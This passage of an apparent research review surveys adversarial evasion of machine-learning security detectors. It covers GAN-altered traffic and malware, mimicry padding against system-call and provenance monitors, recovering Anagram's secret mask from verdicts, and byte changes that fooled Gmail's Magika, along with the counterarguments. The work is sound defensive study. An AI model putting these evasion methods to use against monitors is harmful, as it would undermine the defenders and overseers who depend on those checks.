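| Neural network | 82.70 | 1.56 | 48.44 |
| Logistic regression | 79.85 | 1.23 | 34.00 |
| Random forest | 73.28 | 1.32 | 25.98 |
| Support vector machine | 82.37 | 0.04 | 25.66 |
| Decision tree | 75.13 | 0.38 | 10.49 |
| Naive Bayes | 84.94 | 0.00 | 0.62 |

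The nearest-neighbours detector, which labels a record by comparing it with similar training records, recovered almost completely, but Naive Bayes did not recover at all. Naive Bayes treats each feature as separate evidence, so a few extreme values may have outweighed the rest, though Lin and colleagues did not test this explanation.

The experiment shows that IDSGAN's success depended on how freely the attacker could change features, but not how freely a real attacker could change them. Lin and colleagues chose the extra features to hold fixed at random from two groups, rather than by whether an attacker could change them. One group summarises up to 100 earlier connections to the same computer or service. An attacker would have to make more connections to change these features, and other people's traffic might also affect them. Since Lin and colleagues never produced raw traffic, neither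 experiment shows whether the altered records describe attacks that anyone could carry out.

### Changing packets instead of records

In *Evaluating and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detectors*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2021) altered the packets themselves. First, a GAN generates target feature vectors that look benign but remain close to those of the original attack. Its discriminator learns from benign traffic that the attacker has collected, without querying the target detector. Second, a search algorithm tries different versions of the attack traffic and keeps those whose features come closest to the targets.

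The search can only change the timing of the original packets, without deleting or reordering them, and insert extra packets, most of which the victim should ignore. This exploits the weakness that Ptacek and Newsham described, in which a monitor accepts a packet that the protected computer discards. In the main tests, the attacker could add at most one packet for every two original ones and make the traffic last up to five times as long.

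The main target was Kitsune, an anomaly detector built from a group of neural networks. The table gives Han and colleagues' evasion rate for malicious packets, as a percentage of the number that Kitsune detected before alteration.

| Type of attack traffic | Attacker knows all the features | Attacker knows none of them |
|---|---|---|
| Botnet scanning for devices | 99.42 | 83.46 |
| Fuzzing (sending unexpected inputs) | 98.69 | 82.68 |
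| Port scanning | 97.66 | 35.56 |
| Denial of service through a device-discovery protocol | 78.53 | 53.19 |
| Password guessing | 71.81 | 49.50 |
| Distributed denial of service | 55.94 | 33.06 |

An attacker who did not know the features had to guess them from those that such systems commonly use. Distributed denial of service was the hardest attack to hide because its original anomaly scores were many orders of magnitude higher than the others'. Han and colleagues also ran the search with ordinary benign vectors as targets. Compared with these, the GAN's targets usually raised the evasion rate by 10% to 20%, and by more than 90% for fuzzing, so the GAN does seem to have helped.

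*Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) objects that researchers who attack network detectors rarely check whether the altered traffic still does any harm. Han and colleagues did check, by replaying the original and altered traffic in a test network. The effect of the attack was unchanged in all six cases. The botnet, for instance, still found the same eight devices. However, the flooding attacks sent data more slowly, which matters because they rely on volume.

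As a defence, Han and colleagues then simulated their attack, measured which features it moved closest to its targets, and removed the 20% that were easiest to manipulate. This reduced evasion of Kitsune by more than 50% in most cases and changed its F1 score, a combined measure of missed attacks and false alerts, by no more than 5%. Training the detector on altered feature vectors helped much less. But they used the same attack to choose which features to remove and to test the result, so an attacker who concentrated on the remaining features might do better.

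The attack's success also depends heavily on the target. In *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran Han and colleagues' software against five detectors whose features it had not been built for, and the software's average success rate ranged from 27% to 58%. Liu and colleagues' own attack averaged about 97% across six detectors, including Kitsune. It also works only by changing packet timing and inserting dummy packets, with at most ten changes per sequence. It uses reinforcement learning instead of a GAN, and learns from whether the target blocks its traffic. These rates count all malicious flows, including any that the detectors would have missed without the attack.

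Neither attack is designed to hide packet contents. Han and colleagues say that theirs fails against a system that also inspects those contents, unless the attacker uses another method to disguise them. But encryption often prevents such inspection, so many learned detectors rely only on packet sizes and timing.

Live traffic also has to be altered as it is sent. *NetGuise* (Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy, 2026) measured the effect of this on attacks against classifiers that a censor might use to recognise forbidden applications from the first few packets of a connection. The method disguises one application as another by padding and delaying packets, but it cannot shrink a packet or send one before it is available. When it could examine the whole opening sequence before choosing its changes, it succeeded 82.0% of the time on one dataset and 81.8% on another. When it had to commit to each packet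 before seeing the next, the rates fell to 33.2% and 5.6%. This would be less of a problem for malware that follows a fixed script, since its author knows in advance much of what it will send.

Small changes to traffic can evade a detector if they exploit the way it computes its features. Many systems divide traffic into time windows and calculate statistics for each. In *Out of Sync, Out of Sight*, Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi (2026) shifted packets slightly in time so that they fell into a different window. This reduced detection for flows with enough packets to rearrange, but had almost no effect on other flows.

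Some attacks generate packets directly, so they don't need to turn a changed feature vector back into traffic. *Packet-Level Adversarial Network Traffic Crafting using Sequence Generative Adversarial Networks* (2021) describes a GAN that writes each packet one byte at a time, under constraints intended to keep the attack working. In *Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS*, Jin and Apostolaki (2024) consider producing realisable inputs the most critical step for defenders who want to test their own classifiers. According to Wu and colleagues, PANTS combines gradients with a solver that enforces the rules of real traffic, which takes more computation and requires access to the model.

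### How the gap varies between domains

The distance between a generator's output and a real input depends on what the detector examines.

| Domain | What the attacker controls | What must keep working | How directly output becomes a real input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | Timing, padding and extra packets from the attacker's machines; replies only if they control both ends | The connection and the effect of the attack | Indirectly, because features are linked and the attacker has to search for suitable packets |
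| Executables | The contents of the file, within the rules of its format | The program must load, run and do the same harm | Indirectly for lists of functions; almost directly for bytes added at the end |
| PDFs | The elements that make up the document | The file must open and its hidden attack must run | Indirectly, but usually with few side effects |
| Phishing pages | The page and most of its address | The page must load, convince the victim and collect their details | Fairly directly for features of the address; less so for outside records, such as the age of the domain |
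| Face or fingerprint checks | What the camera or sensor captures | The disguise must work at different angles and in different conditions | Directly as an image, but the attacker may then have to make a physical object |

The gap between a changed feature vector and a working attack gives phishing detectors little protection, because the attacker builds the page. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) therefore considers freely chosen changes a reasonable test for most features of a phishing address, but not for linked network features.

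In face recognition, an attacker can turn a changed feature vector directly into an image, but may still have to make that image work in front of a camera. Pierazzi and colleagues discuss an attack that used printed spectacle frames. Its designers had to choose colours that a printer could reproduce and allow for head movements, and the attack could still fail under some lighting or at some distances. An attacker who could submit an image file without using the camera would avoid these problems.

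A generator can easily change an executable by adding bytes to the end, which it can choose with almost no restrictions because they do not affect how the program runs. But as Pierazzi and colleagues note, a defender can defeat this attack by removing redundant bytes before the detector reads the file.

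## The difference between fooling one detector and being undetectable

When an altered file gets past a detector, the attacker has shown that the file crosses that detector's boundary. Even a near-total evasion rate does not establish the much stronger claim that no detector could tell the file from benign software. The right response depends on which claim is true. If the attack has only crossed one boundary, a detector that draws the boundary elsewhere may catch it using the same features. If those features contain nothing that separates the attack from benign activity, retraining cannot help, and the designer has to observe something else or limit the harm in other ways.

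### A limit on every detector

Suppose that malicious inputs, in the form in which the detector receives them, follow a distribution *P*, and benign inputs a distribution *Q*. For any set *S* of inputs, *P*(*S*) is the share of malicious inputs that belong to it and *Q*(*S*) the share of benign ones. The total variation distance *d* is the largest gap between these shares:

$$d=\max_S\,[P(S)-Q(S)].$$

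It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no inputs in common.

At a given threshold, a detector flags some set of inputs *F*. Its detection rate is *P*(*F*) and its false positive rate is *Q*(*F*). Since no set has a gap larger than *d*,

$$\text{detection rate}\le\text{false positive rate}+d.$$

The derivation assumes nothing about how the detector works, so the limit applies to a neural network, a written rule or an analyst looking at the same data. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) uses this limit to study whether software can recognise text written by a language model, a problem that has prompted much of the recent debate about undetectability.

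If the distance is 0.3 and the operator accepts a false positive rate of 0.1%, no detector can catch more than 30.1% of attacks. In the example network, a detector at that limit would catch about 30 of the day's 100 malicious flows and raise about 1,000 false alerts.

Even an ideal detector may fall far below this ceiling. Suppose 30% of malicious flows contact a server that no benign flow ever contacts, and the flows are otherwise alike. The distance is 0.3, and a detector can catch that 30% without any false alerts. Suppose instead that 65% of malicious flows and 35% of benign flows last longer than a minute, and nothing else separates them. The distance is again 0.3, but flagging every long flow would give a false positive rate of 35%. To lower that rate to 0.1%, the detector would have to flag only one in 350 long flows, chosen at random, and it would then catch about 0.19% of attacks.

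To get as close as possible to the ceiling on detection performance, a detector's designer needs to know the distributions of both real and generated data. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) points out that designers of text detectors can query a language model to learn what its output looks like. A network defender usually can't query an attacker's generator.

### What GAN theory adds

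Suppose the ideal discriminator, *p*<sub>data</sub>/(*p*<sub>data</sub> + *p*<sub>g</sub>), takes benign inputs as the real data and altered attacks as the generated data. Its output is below 1/2 exactly for inputs that are more common among the attacks than among the benign inputs. Flagging those inputs produces the largest possible gap, *d*, between the share of attacks flagged and the share of benign inputs flagged. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that when both kinds of input are equally common, the lowest average error is (1 − *d*)/2, or 35% when *d* is 0.3.

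If the optimal discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, the two distributions match and the distance *d* between them is 0. A detector's detection rate then equals its false positive rate, so at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector on the example network would catch one malicious flow every ten days.

An ordinary GAN is trained to match the distribution of real data, but most attack GANs are not trained to match benign data. MalGAN's loss does not reward resemblance to benign software. If the target wrongly passed every program that called all 160 functions, the generator could succeed by adding all 160 to every file, even if no benign program called them all. Hu and Tan considered it an advantage that the generator could move its output far from the detector's training data. A retrained detector caught all of these samples, so they were distinguishable from benign software. NIDSGAN rewards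 resemblance to real attacks rather than to benign traffic.

The GANs that Gibert and Han and their colleagues trained imitate benign data, but an evasion rate against existing detectors does not measure how far the generated data still is from benign data. That distance can be large. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) trained an image GAN until its pictures were remarkably good, froze the generator, and trained a new discriminator from scratch. The new discriminator separated real from generated images almost perfectly, sometimes after fewer than 50 training steps.

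The proposed explanation is that a generator that turns a short list of random numbers into a large image can produce only a thin slice of all possible images. Real images probably occupy a thin slice too, and two such slices almost never coincide, so some discriminator can separate them perfectly, however similar the images look. The proof relies on continuous values and doesn't carry over directly to packet counts or yes-or-no features. But the experiment still gives a designer good reason to train a fresh detector on a generator's output before concluding that the output is undetectable.

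### The argument that generators will defeat every detector

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) argues that better language models bring machine-written text closer to human writing, which makes even the best possible detector worse. In its experiments, the estimated distance between the two consistently fell as the models became more advanced. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) goes further, calling detection a "transient phenomenon" that works only until the generator is close enough to its target.

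Applied to security, the argument needs four premises:

1. A generator can make malicious inputs follow the same distribution as benign ones.
2. The inputs still do their harm.
3. The defender observes nothing beyond what the generator has matched.
4. The defender judges each input separately.

If all four premises are true, the distance is 0 and no detector can do better than flagging inputs at random. The mathematics is sound, but each premise is doubtful in security.

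Language models learn from an enormous public collection of human writing, yet *Uncertainty in Authorship* cites evidence of structural limits on how closely they can match it. An attacker trying to match benign traffic often has to imitate an organisation whose traffic they have never observed. Schnell notes that there is no single distribution of human writing, because a novelist and a schoolchild in an exam write differently. Benign traffic also varies, for example between an accountant's laptop and a web server, so a generator trained on a public dataset may learn patterns that aren't normal for the target. This variety can also help the attacker, since a detector that tolerates many kinds of normal activity gives malicious activity more ways to pass as benign.

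Generated text only has to resemble human writing, but an attack must also do harm, which can make it easier to detect. Suppose every working version of an attack must read at least 100 customer records an hour, which only 2% of benign sessions do. The total variation distance between malicious and benign sessions is then at least 0.98, however good the generator is. But if the malicious sessions match that 2% in every other respect, a detector limited to a 0.1% false positive rate can flag only one in 20 sessions that read this many records, so it catches only 5% of attacks. The need to do harm therefore helps the defender most when the harm requires something that benign users almost never do.

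Extracting features can shrink the distance but never increase it. A detector that receives the original packets or programs can divide inputs in any way that a detector using feature vectors can, and it may be able to divide them better. For example, two flows with identical packet counts and durations may go to very different servers. As Schnell points out, observing more cannot make the best possible classifier worse, but it may not make it better. The extra information doesn't help if the attacker can match it too, and a real detector may need more training data to use it well.

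**Observing repeatedly.** Over *n* independent observations from the same source, the distance can grow to as much as

$$1-(1-d)^n.$$

For *d* = 0.3 and *n* = 10, this maximum is 97%. The malicious flows that sometimes contact a telltale server reach it, because the chance that ten of them all avoid the server is 0.7<sup>10</sup>, or about 3%. *PacGAN* (2017) gives the exact range of possible distances, which for these numbers is about 66% to 97%. The example with long flows is at the bottom of the range. Even so, a detector that raised an alert when at least nine of ten flows were long would catch about 9% of malicious groups, with a false positive rate of about 0.05% per group. The detector caught 0.19% when it judged single flows.

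Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that, with enough independent samples, detection is possible whenever the distance *d* is above zero. The number of samples needed can grow with 1/*d*<sup>2</sup>, so halving the distance may quadruple it. This is promising for detecting malware that contacts its operator every hour, but much less so for detecting an attacker who needs only one connection or who spreads the work over many machines that the defender cannot link.

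Real observations are rarely independent. Ten flows that follow the same script may add little to what the first one revealed. But if a generator keeps producing the same output, the repetition may expose flows that look ordinary individually. *PacGAN* uses this idea to improve GANs by giving the discriminator several samples at once. In one experiment, a generator produced about 79 of 1,000 possible kinds of image when its discriminator received one image at a time, and about 667 when it received four. An attacker could use the same technique to make generated traffic more varied.

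### Mimicry attacks

In a mimicry attack, the attacker surrounds malicious actions with others that the detector has learned to accept. Wagner and Soto (2002), in *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied monitors that record a program's system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system. They targeted a monitor called pH, which learned short patterns of calls from normal operation and treated unfamiliar patterns as suspicious. They trained pH on the calls a server program made during two days of file downloads, then looked for a version of a known attack that pH would accept.

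Wagner and Soto did not need a GAN to search for mimicry attacks. If *A* is the set of call sequences that the monitor accepts and *M* is the set that achieves the attacker's goal, a mimicry attack exists exactly when *A* and *M* share a sequence. They represented each set as a finite-state machine, a simple model that reads one call at a time, and a program checked for an overlap in less than a second. They enlarged *M* by allowing extra calls that had no effect on the attack, including calls designed to fail.

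For the original attack, there was no overlap, because it could not do its harm without three calls that were unreachable through the patterns pH had learned. Wagner and Soto then wrote a version that an intruder might find just as useful, which added an administrator account directly instead of opening an interactive session. pH accepted a sequence of more than 100 calls for this version, only eight of which carried out the attack.

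The accepted sequence contained no unfamiliar patterns, so a stricter alert threshold for pH would not have helped. But pH did not record the arguments of a call, so opening a software library to read it looked the same as opening the password file to change it. It also ignored whether calls succeeded. Wagner and Soto recommended monitoring both, which might have exposed the padding. They never ran the modified attack against a live system, and they tested only one attack on one program, so the study shows that the risk exists but does not measure how common it is.

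Wagner and Soto also described harm that leaves no trace in system calls. A hijacked mail program could change "is" to "isn't" in every third message while making exactly the same calls as before. For a monitor that receives only those calls, the distance between the attack and normal behavior is 0. They thought an intruder could do only limited damage to the rest of the system this way.

Later monitors also recorded which part of a program made each system call. *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis*, by Kruegel, Kirda and colleagues, noted that researchers generally agreed this made attacks harder, but that it was less clear how much it constrained an intruder. The paper presented a new technique for evading these monitors.

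A more recent approach uses provenance graphs, which connect processes, files and network connections to show how each activity began. In principle, the graph can link an innocent-looking action to the intrusion that caused it. In *Sometimes, You Aren't What You Do* (2023), Goyal, Han and colleagues tested five detectors that use these graphs, some of which they had to rebuild from published descriptions. Their attacker could add activity but could not change the original attack or erase its traces. By adding copies of benign activity, the attacker evaded all five detectors in every case, across more than 100 attack graphs.

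The weakness was in how the detectors summarised the graphs. To make comparison manageable, they cut each graph into small neighbourhoods or short paths. One detector followed connections for only three steps, so it could not trace activity further away back to the intrusion. Several detectors then combined the pieces into a summary of the whole graph, in which enough benign pieces could outweigh the malicious ones. The full graph still contained a complete record of the attack, so the result does not show that the attack was undetectable from that graph.

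The amount of padding needed depended on the detector. In one dataset, attack graphs averaged 28,000 connections and benign graphs 295,000. Evading StreamSpot every time took about 300,000 added connections, but evading ProvDetector, which examined just the 20 most unusual paths, took only about 9,000. Goyal and colleagues also evaluated three detectors at once by applying two kinds of padding in the right order. A general-purpose reinforcement-learning attack ran for seven days without evading StreamSpot, so a defender who tested only with that attack would have badly overestimated the detector.

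Goyal and colleagues then tried the method on a live virtual machine, with a script that visited ordinary websites before the attack continued. An attacker who could read the system's logs evaded all three detectors tested. An attacker who knew only that the victim was using a browser also triggered no alerts, although ProvDetector ranked some paths containing the padding among the most unusual.

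As a remedy, Goyal and colleagues suggested classifying individual processes or small parts of the graph, where benign activity elsewhere has less influence. *Contorter* (Nasr, Rastogi and Tabiban, 2026) reports that newer detectors do this using information about the meaning and order of events, which makes padding with frequent benign events less effective. These detectors preserve more of the original difference between attack and benign activity, but an attacker can try to imitate the added context too.

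## What attackers know, and what they have been seen to do

To imitate the context around benign activity, an attacker must first learn what that context looks like. The GAN attacks described so far all depend on such information, which the researchers usually assumed the attacker had. To train a generator against a detector, an attacker needs some idea of the detector's features, data similar to its training data, and control over the input. Most designs also need the detector's verdicts. A defender can withhold some of these, but researchers disagree about how much protection that gives.

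### What an outsider can find out

In *Modeling Realistic Adversarial Attacks against Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, Apruzzese, Andreolini and colleagues (2021) considered an intruder who already controls a computer inside an organisation and wants to stay hidden from its NIDS. They asked how much the intruder could realistically learn about the detector.

Features are the easiest part to guess. Every NIDS works from packets or summaries of them, so an expert can expect it to use features such as duration, packet counts and byte counts. Apruzzese and colleagues considered partial knowledge of the features realistic, complete knowledge hard to obtain and complete ignorance unlikely. Even a stolen training set might not reveal the features, because an organisation may store raw packets and compute the features later. Wrong guesses can weaken the attack, as Han and colleagues' results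 against Kitsune showed.

Training data is harder for attackers to get. An organisation that builds its own NIDS can keep the data on an isolated part of its network, and a vendor keeps its data on its own systems. They can collect similar data instead, but this is easier for malware than for network traffic. Large collections of malicious and benign programs are public, whereas an intruder on one laptop can observe only some of a company's normal traffic.

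Access to verdicts varies most between kinds of detector. Anyone can buy an antivirus program, install it on a spare computer and scan one altered file after another. The program displays a verdict each time, and if the computer is offline, the vendor may never learn of the tests. A NIDS sends its alerts to the organisation's security staff, so an intruder normally gets no answer. Apruzzese and colleagues describe three exceptions:

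- If the organisation blocks suspicious traffic automatically, the intruder can check whether a message reached its destination.
- An intruder who broke into the NIDS console or its logs could read the alerts, although few people have access to either.
- If the NIDS is a commercial product, a skilled and well-funded attacker could buy a copy and experiment on it. They would have to know which product the target uses and reproduce the target's network and settings.

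In the example office network, the malware's operator learns nothing if the NIDS only alerts an analyst, but learns the verdict every time if the system cuts the connection instead. Automatic blocking stops attacks sooner, but it also gives an attacker labels for training a substitute detector.

Collecting verdicts from a working NIDS also creates suspicious traffic. MalGAN needed about 1.3 million verdicts on altered malware, which is more than a day's traffic on the example network. An intruder sending 1,000 test flows a day would need about three and a half years. At a detection rate of 95%, those tests would also nearly double the number of daily alerts at first. An attack that needs fewer verdicts is much easier to hide. The 740 labelled flows in NIDSGAN's most restricted setting would take less than a day at the same pace, and Gibert and colleagues' attack trains without querying the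 target at all.

Attackers can usually control some of the input by changing real files or traffic. To change a feature vector directly, they would have to take over the software that computes it. An intruder with that much control over the NIDS would have simpler ways to avoid detection.

Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that in the most realistic attack on a network intrusion detection system (NIDS), the attacker changes real traffic and knows some of the features the detector uses, but cannot see its verdicts or access its training data. They considered other attacks possible but thought they would require more resources. They based this ranking on reasoning about how organisations deploy these systems, not on measurements of what real intruders had obtained.

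### Why a detector should not depend on secrecy

Cryptographers have long advised against relying on keeping this kind of information from attackers. Kerckhoffs's principle, which security engineers also call open design, holds that a system should remain secure even if an opponent knows everything about it except a secret key. A defender can quickly replace a leaked key, but replacing a detector's features, training data and parameters may take months. A leak from a vendor could also put all its customers at risk at once.

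Models can become public without a leak. Google released Magika, a neural network that identifies file types, as open-source software and also used it in Gmail to help check attachments for malware. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gmail's copy behaved like the public version on several test files. The two had the same parameters, so any outsider had white-box access to one part of Gmail's defences.

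Keeping Magika's parameters private would have given it limited protection, because changes designed to fool one model often also fool another trained on similar data. Nasr and colleagues trained copies of Magika that differed only in their random starting points and the order of their training data. Ten-byte changes designed against one copy fooled another 35% of the time, compared with about 90% for a white-box attack, in which the attacker has the target's parameters. Training more copies and looking for changes that fooled all of them brought the success rate close to that of the white-box attack. Concealing which parts of a file the network examined did not stop this approach, because an attacker who trained up to 4,096 copies with different guesses about those parts could still succeed more than 90% of the time.

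An attacker may not even need a good copy of the detector. Pastrana Portillo (2014), in *Attacks Against Intrusion Detection Networks*, attacked four detectors that inspected requests to a web server. He assumed that the attacker knew the features and had similar training data, but could not query the detectors and did not know their learning algorithms. He trained a simple tree-shaped model on the data to work out which features mattered, and inferred from it that removing every lower-case "i" from a request might evade the detectors. He replaced each one with a capital "I" in a database attack that all four detectors had caught, and all four then passed it. He judged that the attack would still work, because the change of case made no difference to the server. Converting all requests to lower case before inspection would stop this trick, but a defender who relied on secrecy might never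 have looked for it.

### How an attacker can recover Anagram's secret

A detector can also include a deliberate secret, like a cryptographic key. Anagram, a network anomaly detector published in 2006, learns which short strings of bytes occur in normal traffic. It scores a packet mainly by the share of its strings that are unfamiliar. An attacker can lower the score by padding the packet with familiar strings, so Anagram's designers added a secret mask that divides the packet's bytes into two or more groups. Anagram scores each group as a separate packet and uses the highest score. An attacker who doesn't know the mask cannot tell where to put the padding.

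Pastrana Portillo showed how to recover the mask using only Anagram's verdicts of "normal" or "anomalous". The attacker first adds unusual bytes to a normal packet until its score is just below the threshold, so that one more unusual byte in the highest-scoring group would raise an alert. The attacker then tries an unusual byte in each position in turn. The positions that raise an alert belong to that group, and its boundaries are where the verdict changes. The attacker repeats the process to find the other groups. Results near a boundary can be misleading, so the attacker runs the test with several packets and takes a majority vote.

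Pastrana Portillo tested masks of 128 to 256 bytes with two to seven groups. Using votes from 40 packets, the attack recovered every two-group mask perfectly, and the average error for more complicated masks was at most 8%. The attack took about two minutes in the slowest of the recommended settings.

Once the mask was known, Anagram was easier to evade than it would have been without one. The mask divides each packet, which creates unfamiliar strings where pieces from different places join, even in normal traffic. The operator therefore has to raise the threshold to avoid false alerts, and an attacker who knows the boundaries can place malicious code at them. In one example, Pastrana Portillo padded a malicious web script in the ordinary way. Anagram without a mask scored it 0.45 and flagged it. The masked version, whose threshold was 0.55, scored the same padded script 0.53, so the higher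 threshold alone would have let it through. When he arranged the script to fit the mask, its score fell to 0.38.

Under Kerckhoffs's principle, the mask can be secret because it is easy to replace. But a good cryptographic key stays secret even when an opponent can collect many outputs, and Anagram's mask did not. Pastrana Portillo suggested choosing a new mask for every packet, which would defeat his method, but he did not test how that would affect detection.

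The attack also needs the detector's verdicts, which a NIDS normally gives only to its operators. Pastrana Portillo did not claim the attack was feasible in practice. He suggested that an outside auditor might have temporary control of the detector, or that an intruder might get verdicts from an insider or from small differences in response time. The result shows that the mask is not a guarantee, but it does not show that anyone could have recovered the mask from an ordinary working installation.

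### What secrecy still buys

A secret can still make an attack take more time and resources. After the tests on Gmail, Nasr and colleagues trained a private version of Magika that uses a secret key and one round of the AES encryption algorithm to scramble each 16-byte block of a file before the network examines it. An attacker without the key can't predict how changing a byte will affect what the network receives. More rounds would hide the input better but destroy patterns the network needs, and its accuracy fell substantially as the number of rounds increased.

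Nasr and colleagues tested this defence by training 512 substitutes with different keys and searching for changes that fooled all of them. Even with 50 changed bytes, the attack succeeded only 20% of the time. The defence adds less than a microsecond per file, and Google has deployed it in Gmail. Nasr and colleagues do not claim it would stop an attacker who obtained the key or could send a very large number of test files.

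Secrecy can also force an attacker to work with old information. In one of elShehaby and Matrawy's experiments, daily retraining made attacks designed against the previous day's model much less effective. A secret is therefore useful to a designer because attackers must spend more time and money, and the designer has more chances to notice them while they do. The rest of the system should still limit the damage if the secret gets out.

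### The case that these attacks are impractical

Some researchers think the subject receives too much attention. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that real attackers use simple tactics against learned detectors, and that this is why security practitioners have not prioritised defences against more sophisticated attacks. Apruzzese also led the 2021 analysis of NIDS.

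Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), presenting the work at a conference, described a search of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures and misuse. They found no real incident that involved adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model err) or the calculation of gradients. This finding also covers GANs, because training one involves calculating gradients.

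Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues then obtained data from a security company's deep-learning phishing detector. In July 2022 the detector had given uncertain results for roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to review by hand. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. The researchers looked closely at a small number of the others and found tricks that had been known for decades.

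Part of their explanation is that an attacker wants to steal a password or install malware, and will choose the working method that takes the least money and effort. Researchers usually measure the effort of an attack by the number of queries it makes, which leaves out human time. In a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors, the winning team needed 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team needed 608 but submitted first. Both teams relied only on their own expertise. Of 88 papers on attacks and defences for machine learning at leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021, only three gave any cost in money, and none measured the cost of people's work.

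Real systems also contain more than one model. Facebook's spam detection, for example, has several layers that combine machine learning with other methods, and the early layers are meant to block attacks that rely on repeated queries. Because the final decision is delayed and depends on more than one layer, a spammer learns little from any single attempt.

ElShehaby and Matrawy make a more detailed argument about NIDS in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They use an attack tree, a diagram that divides an attacker's goal into the steps needed to reach it. One branch covers changes to feature vectors, which they consider highly impractical because an outsider cannot reach the vectors. The other covers changes to packets, which face much the same constraints that Pierazzi and colleagues described. The attacker also needs to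 know how the detector prepares its data. Many studies described as black-box assume the attacker knows the feature set, so ElShehaby and Matrawy consider the term misleading.

They identified three approaches in the research that might work in practice, and found a weakness in each:

| Approach | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blind changes | Add random padding to packets without consulting the detector | The padding may have no effect, or make the attack easier to detect |
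| Indirect observation | Infer the detector's behaviour from response times, processor use or lost packets | These signals also depend on network load and hardware, and collecting them takes prolonged access |
| Substitute detector | Train on similar traffic and hope that the attack transfers | The study they reviewed gave the attacker half of the target's training data |

ElShehaby and Matrawy also ask why an attacker who could see a detector's verdicts would use gradients when trial and error might be enough. In *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), they repeat that outsiders cannot normally query a NIDS. They still test their own detectors against white-box attacks, because they reason that a defence that works against a strong attacker should also work against a weaker one.

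There are strong reasons to doubt that gradient attacks are practical against a NIDS run for a single organisation. These reasons are weaker when applied to evasion in general, because an attacker may also evade the detector by trial and error. The attacker can learn from what the system blocks, as in Liu and colleagues' attack. The obstacles to querying a NIDS also do not protect an antivirus program that attackers can install on their own computers.

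The phishing data is also limited, because it contained only pages the detector was unsure about. If an attacker had found a way to make pages look clearly benign, those pages would not have been in the sample. The data therefore shows that simple tricks can make a working detector uncertain, but it provides little evidence about the methods behind pages the detector confidently passed.

### What practitioners report

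*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 271 people who worked with AI in industry. Respondents said whether third parties could access their training data, model, inputs and outputs. According to their answers, 4.1% of the systems gave outsiders the access needed for white-box evasion, and 34.6% gave them enough for black-box evasion. Another 7.4% accepted inputs from outsiders but gave them no access to the outputs, so an attacker would have to design the attack against another model and hope that it transferred.

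The survey also found a mismatch between the number of queries systems allowed and the number published attacks needed. The table compares the survey's answers with the smallest number of queries reported for 11 black-box evasion attacks.

| Queries | Respondents whose systems allowed this many (%) | Published attacks that needed this many |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37 | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 16 | 2 |
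| 100 to 1,000 | 5 | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7 | 1 |
| More than 100,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Unlimited | 16 | – |
| No answer | 19 | – |

Most respondents who answered allowed no queries, very few, or an unlimited number. An attack that needed 1.3 million verdicts, as MalGAN did, would be possible mainly against the systems with no limit. Grosse and colleagues note that a limit is easy to add, so researchers should not assume that unlimited access will last. But a limit of 1,000 queries would still permit most of the attacks in the table.

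These figures cover AI systems of every kind, and only about one respondent in seven worked for a cybersecurity company, so they do not measure what share of malware detectors or NIDS an outsider can query. Respondents also reported only the access they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real exposure may be greater. Respondents who knew more about AI security did not report tighter access, which suggests that other considerations, such as the product's purpose, determine who can use a model.

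### Tests of deployed systems and known incidents

The best evidence that a sophisticated attack can work against a deployed system comes from a test on Gmail by Nasr and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google or Google DeepMind. They had the Gmail team's permission and sent malware only to their own accounts. They used gradients, not a GAN, to choose which bytes to change.

Gmail first compares an attachment with known signatures. If it finds no match, Magika and other tools identify the file type and send the file to a specialised scanner. Nasr and colleagues changed files so that Magika would send them to the wrong scanner, for example a PDF to a scanner for Windows programs. They did not try to fool the specialised scanners themselves.

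The attack changed only bytes that did not affect how the file worked, such as comments in a PDF or names inside a ZIP archive. Changing at most 13 bytes per file caused Magika to misidentify 90% of files across seven common formats. This figure does not measure how often malware got through Gmail.

Nasr and colleagues tested the whole system with one malicious PDF, choosing a file that popular antivirus scanners did not already recognise. They changed it to fool both Magika and older file-type tools, and removed the ".pdf" extension, which would have made Gmail send it directly to the PDF scanner. Gmail delivered the altered file to their second account, and it still opened as a PDF on a computer running Ubuntu Linux. One file is enough to prove that the attack was possible, but not to estimate how often it would have worked. Google's new version of Magika, with its secret key, has since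 made the published attacks ineffective.

Nasr and colleagues accept that attackers usually have easier options than using gradients, but consider Magika an exception. Disguising malware from a specialised scanner can take a lot of skilled work, whereas fooling Magika took a few bytes and a public model. An attacker looking for the easiest method might therefore have chosen gradients against Magika.

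After an earlier version of Chrome's phishing detector proved vulnerable to evasion, Google added a neural network that classifies images of web pages, according to *A Good Fishman Knows All the Angles* (2023). The study tested the new detector by trying to evade it. Chrome is easier to experiment on than a NIDS because an attacker can open a page in their own copy of the browser and check whether a warning appears.

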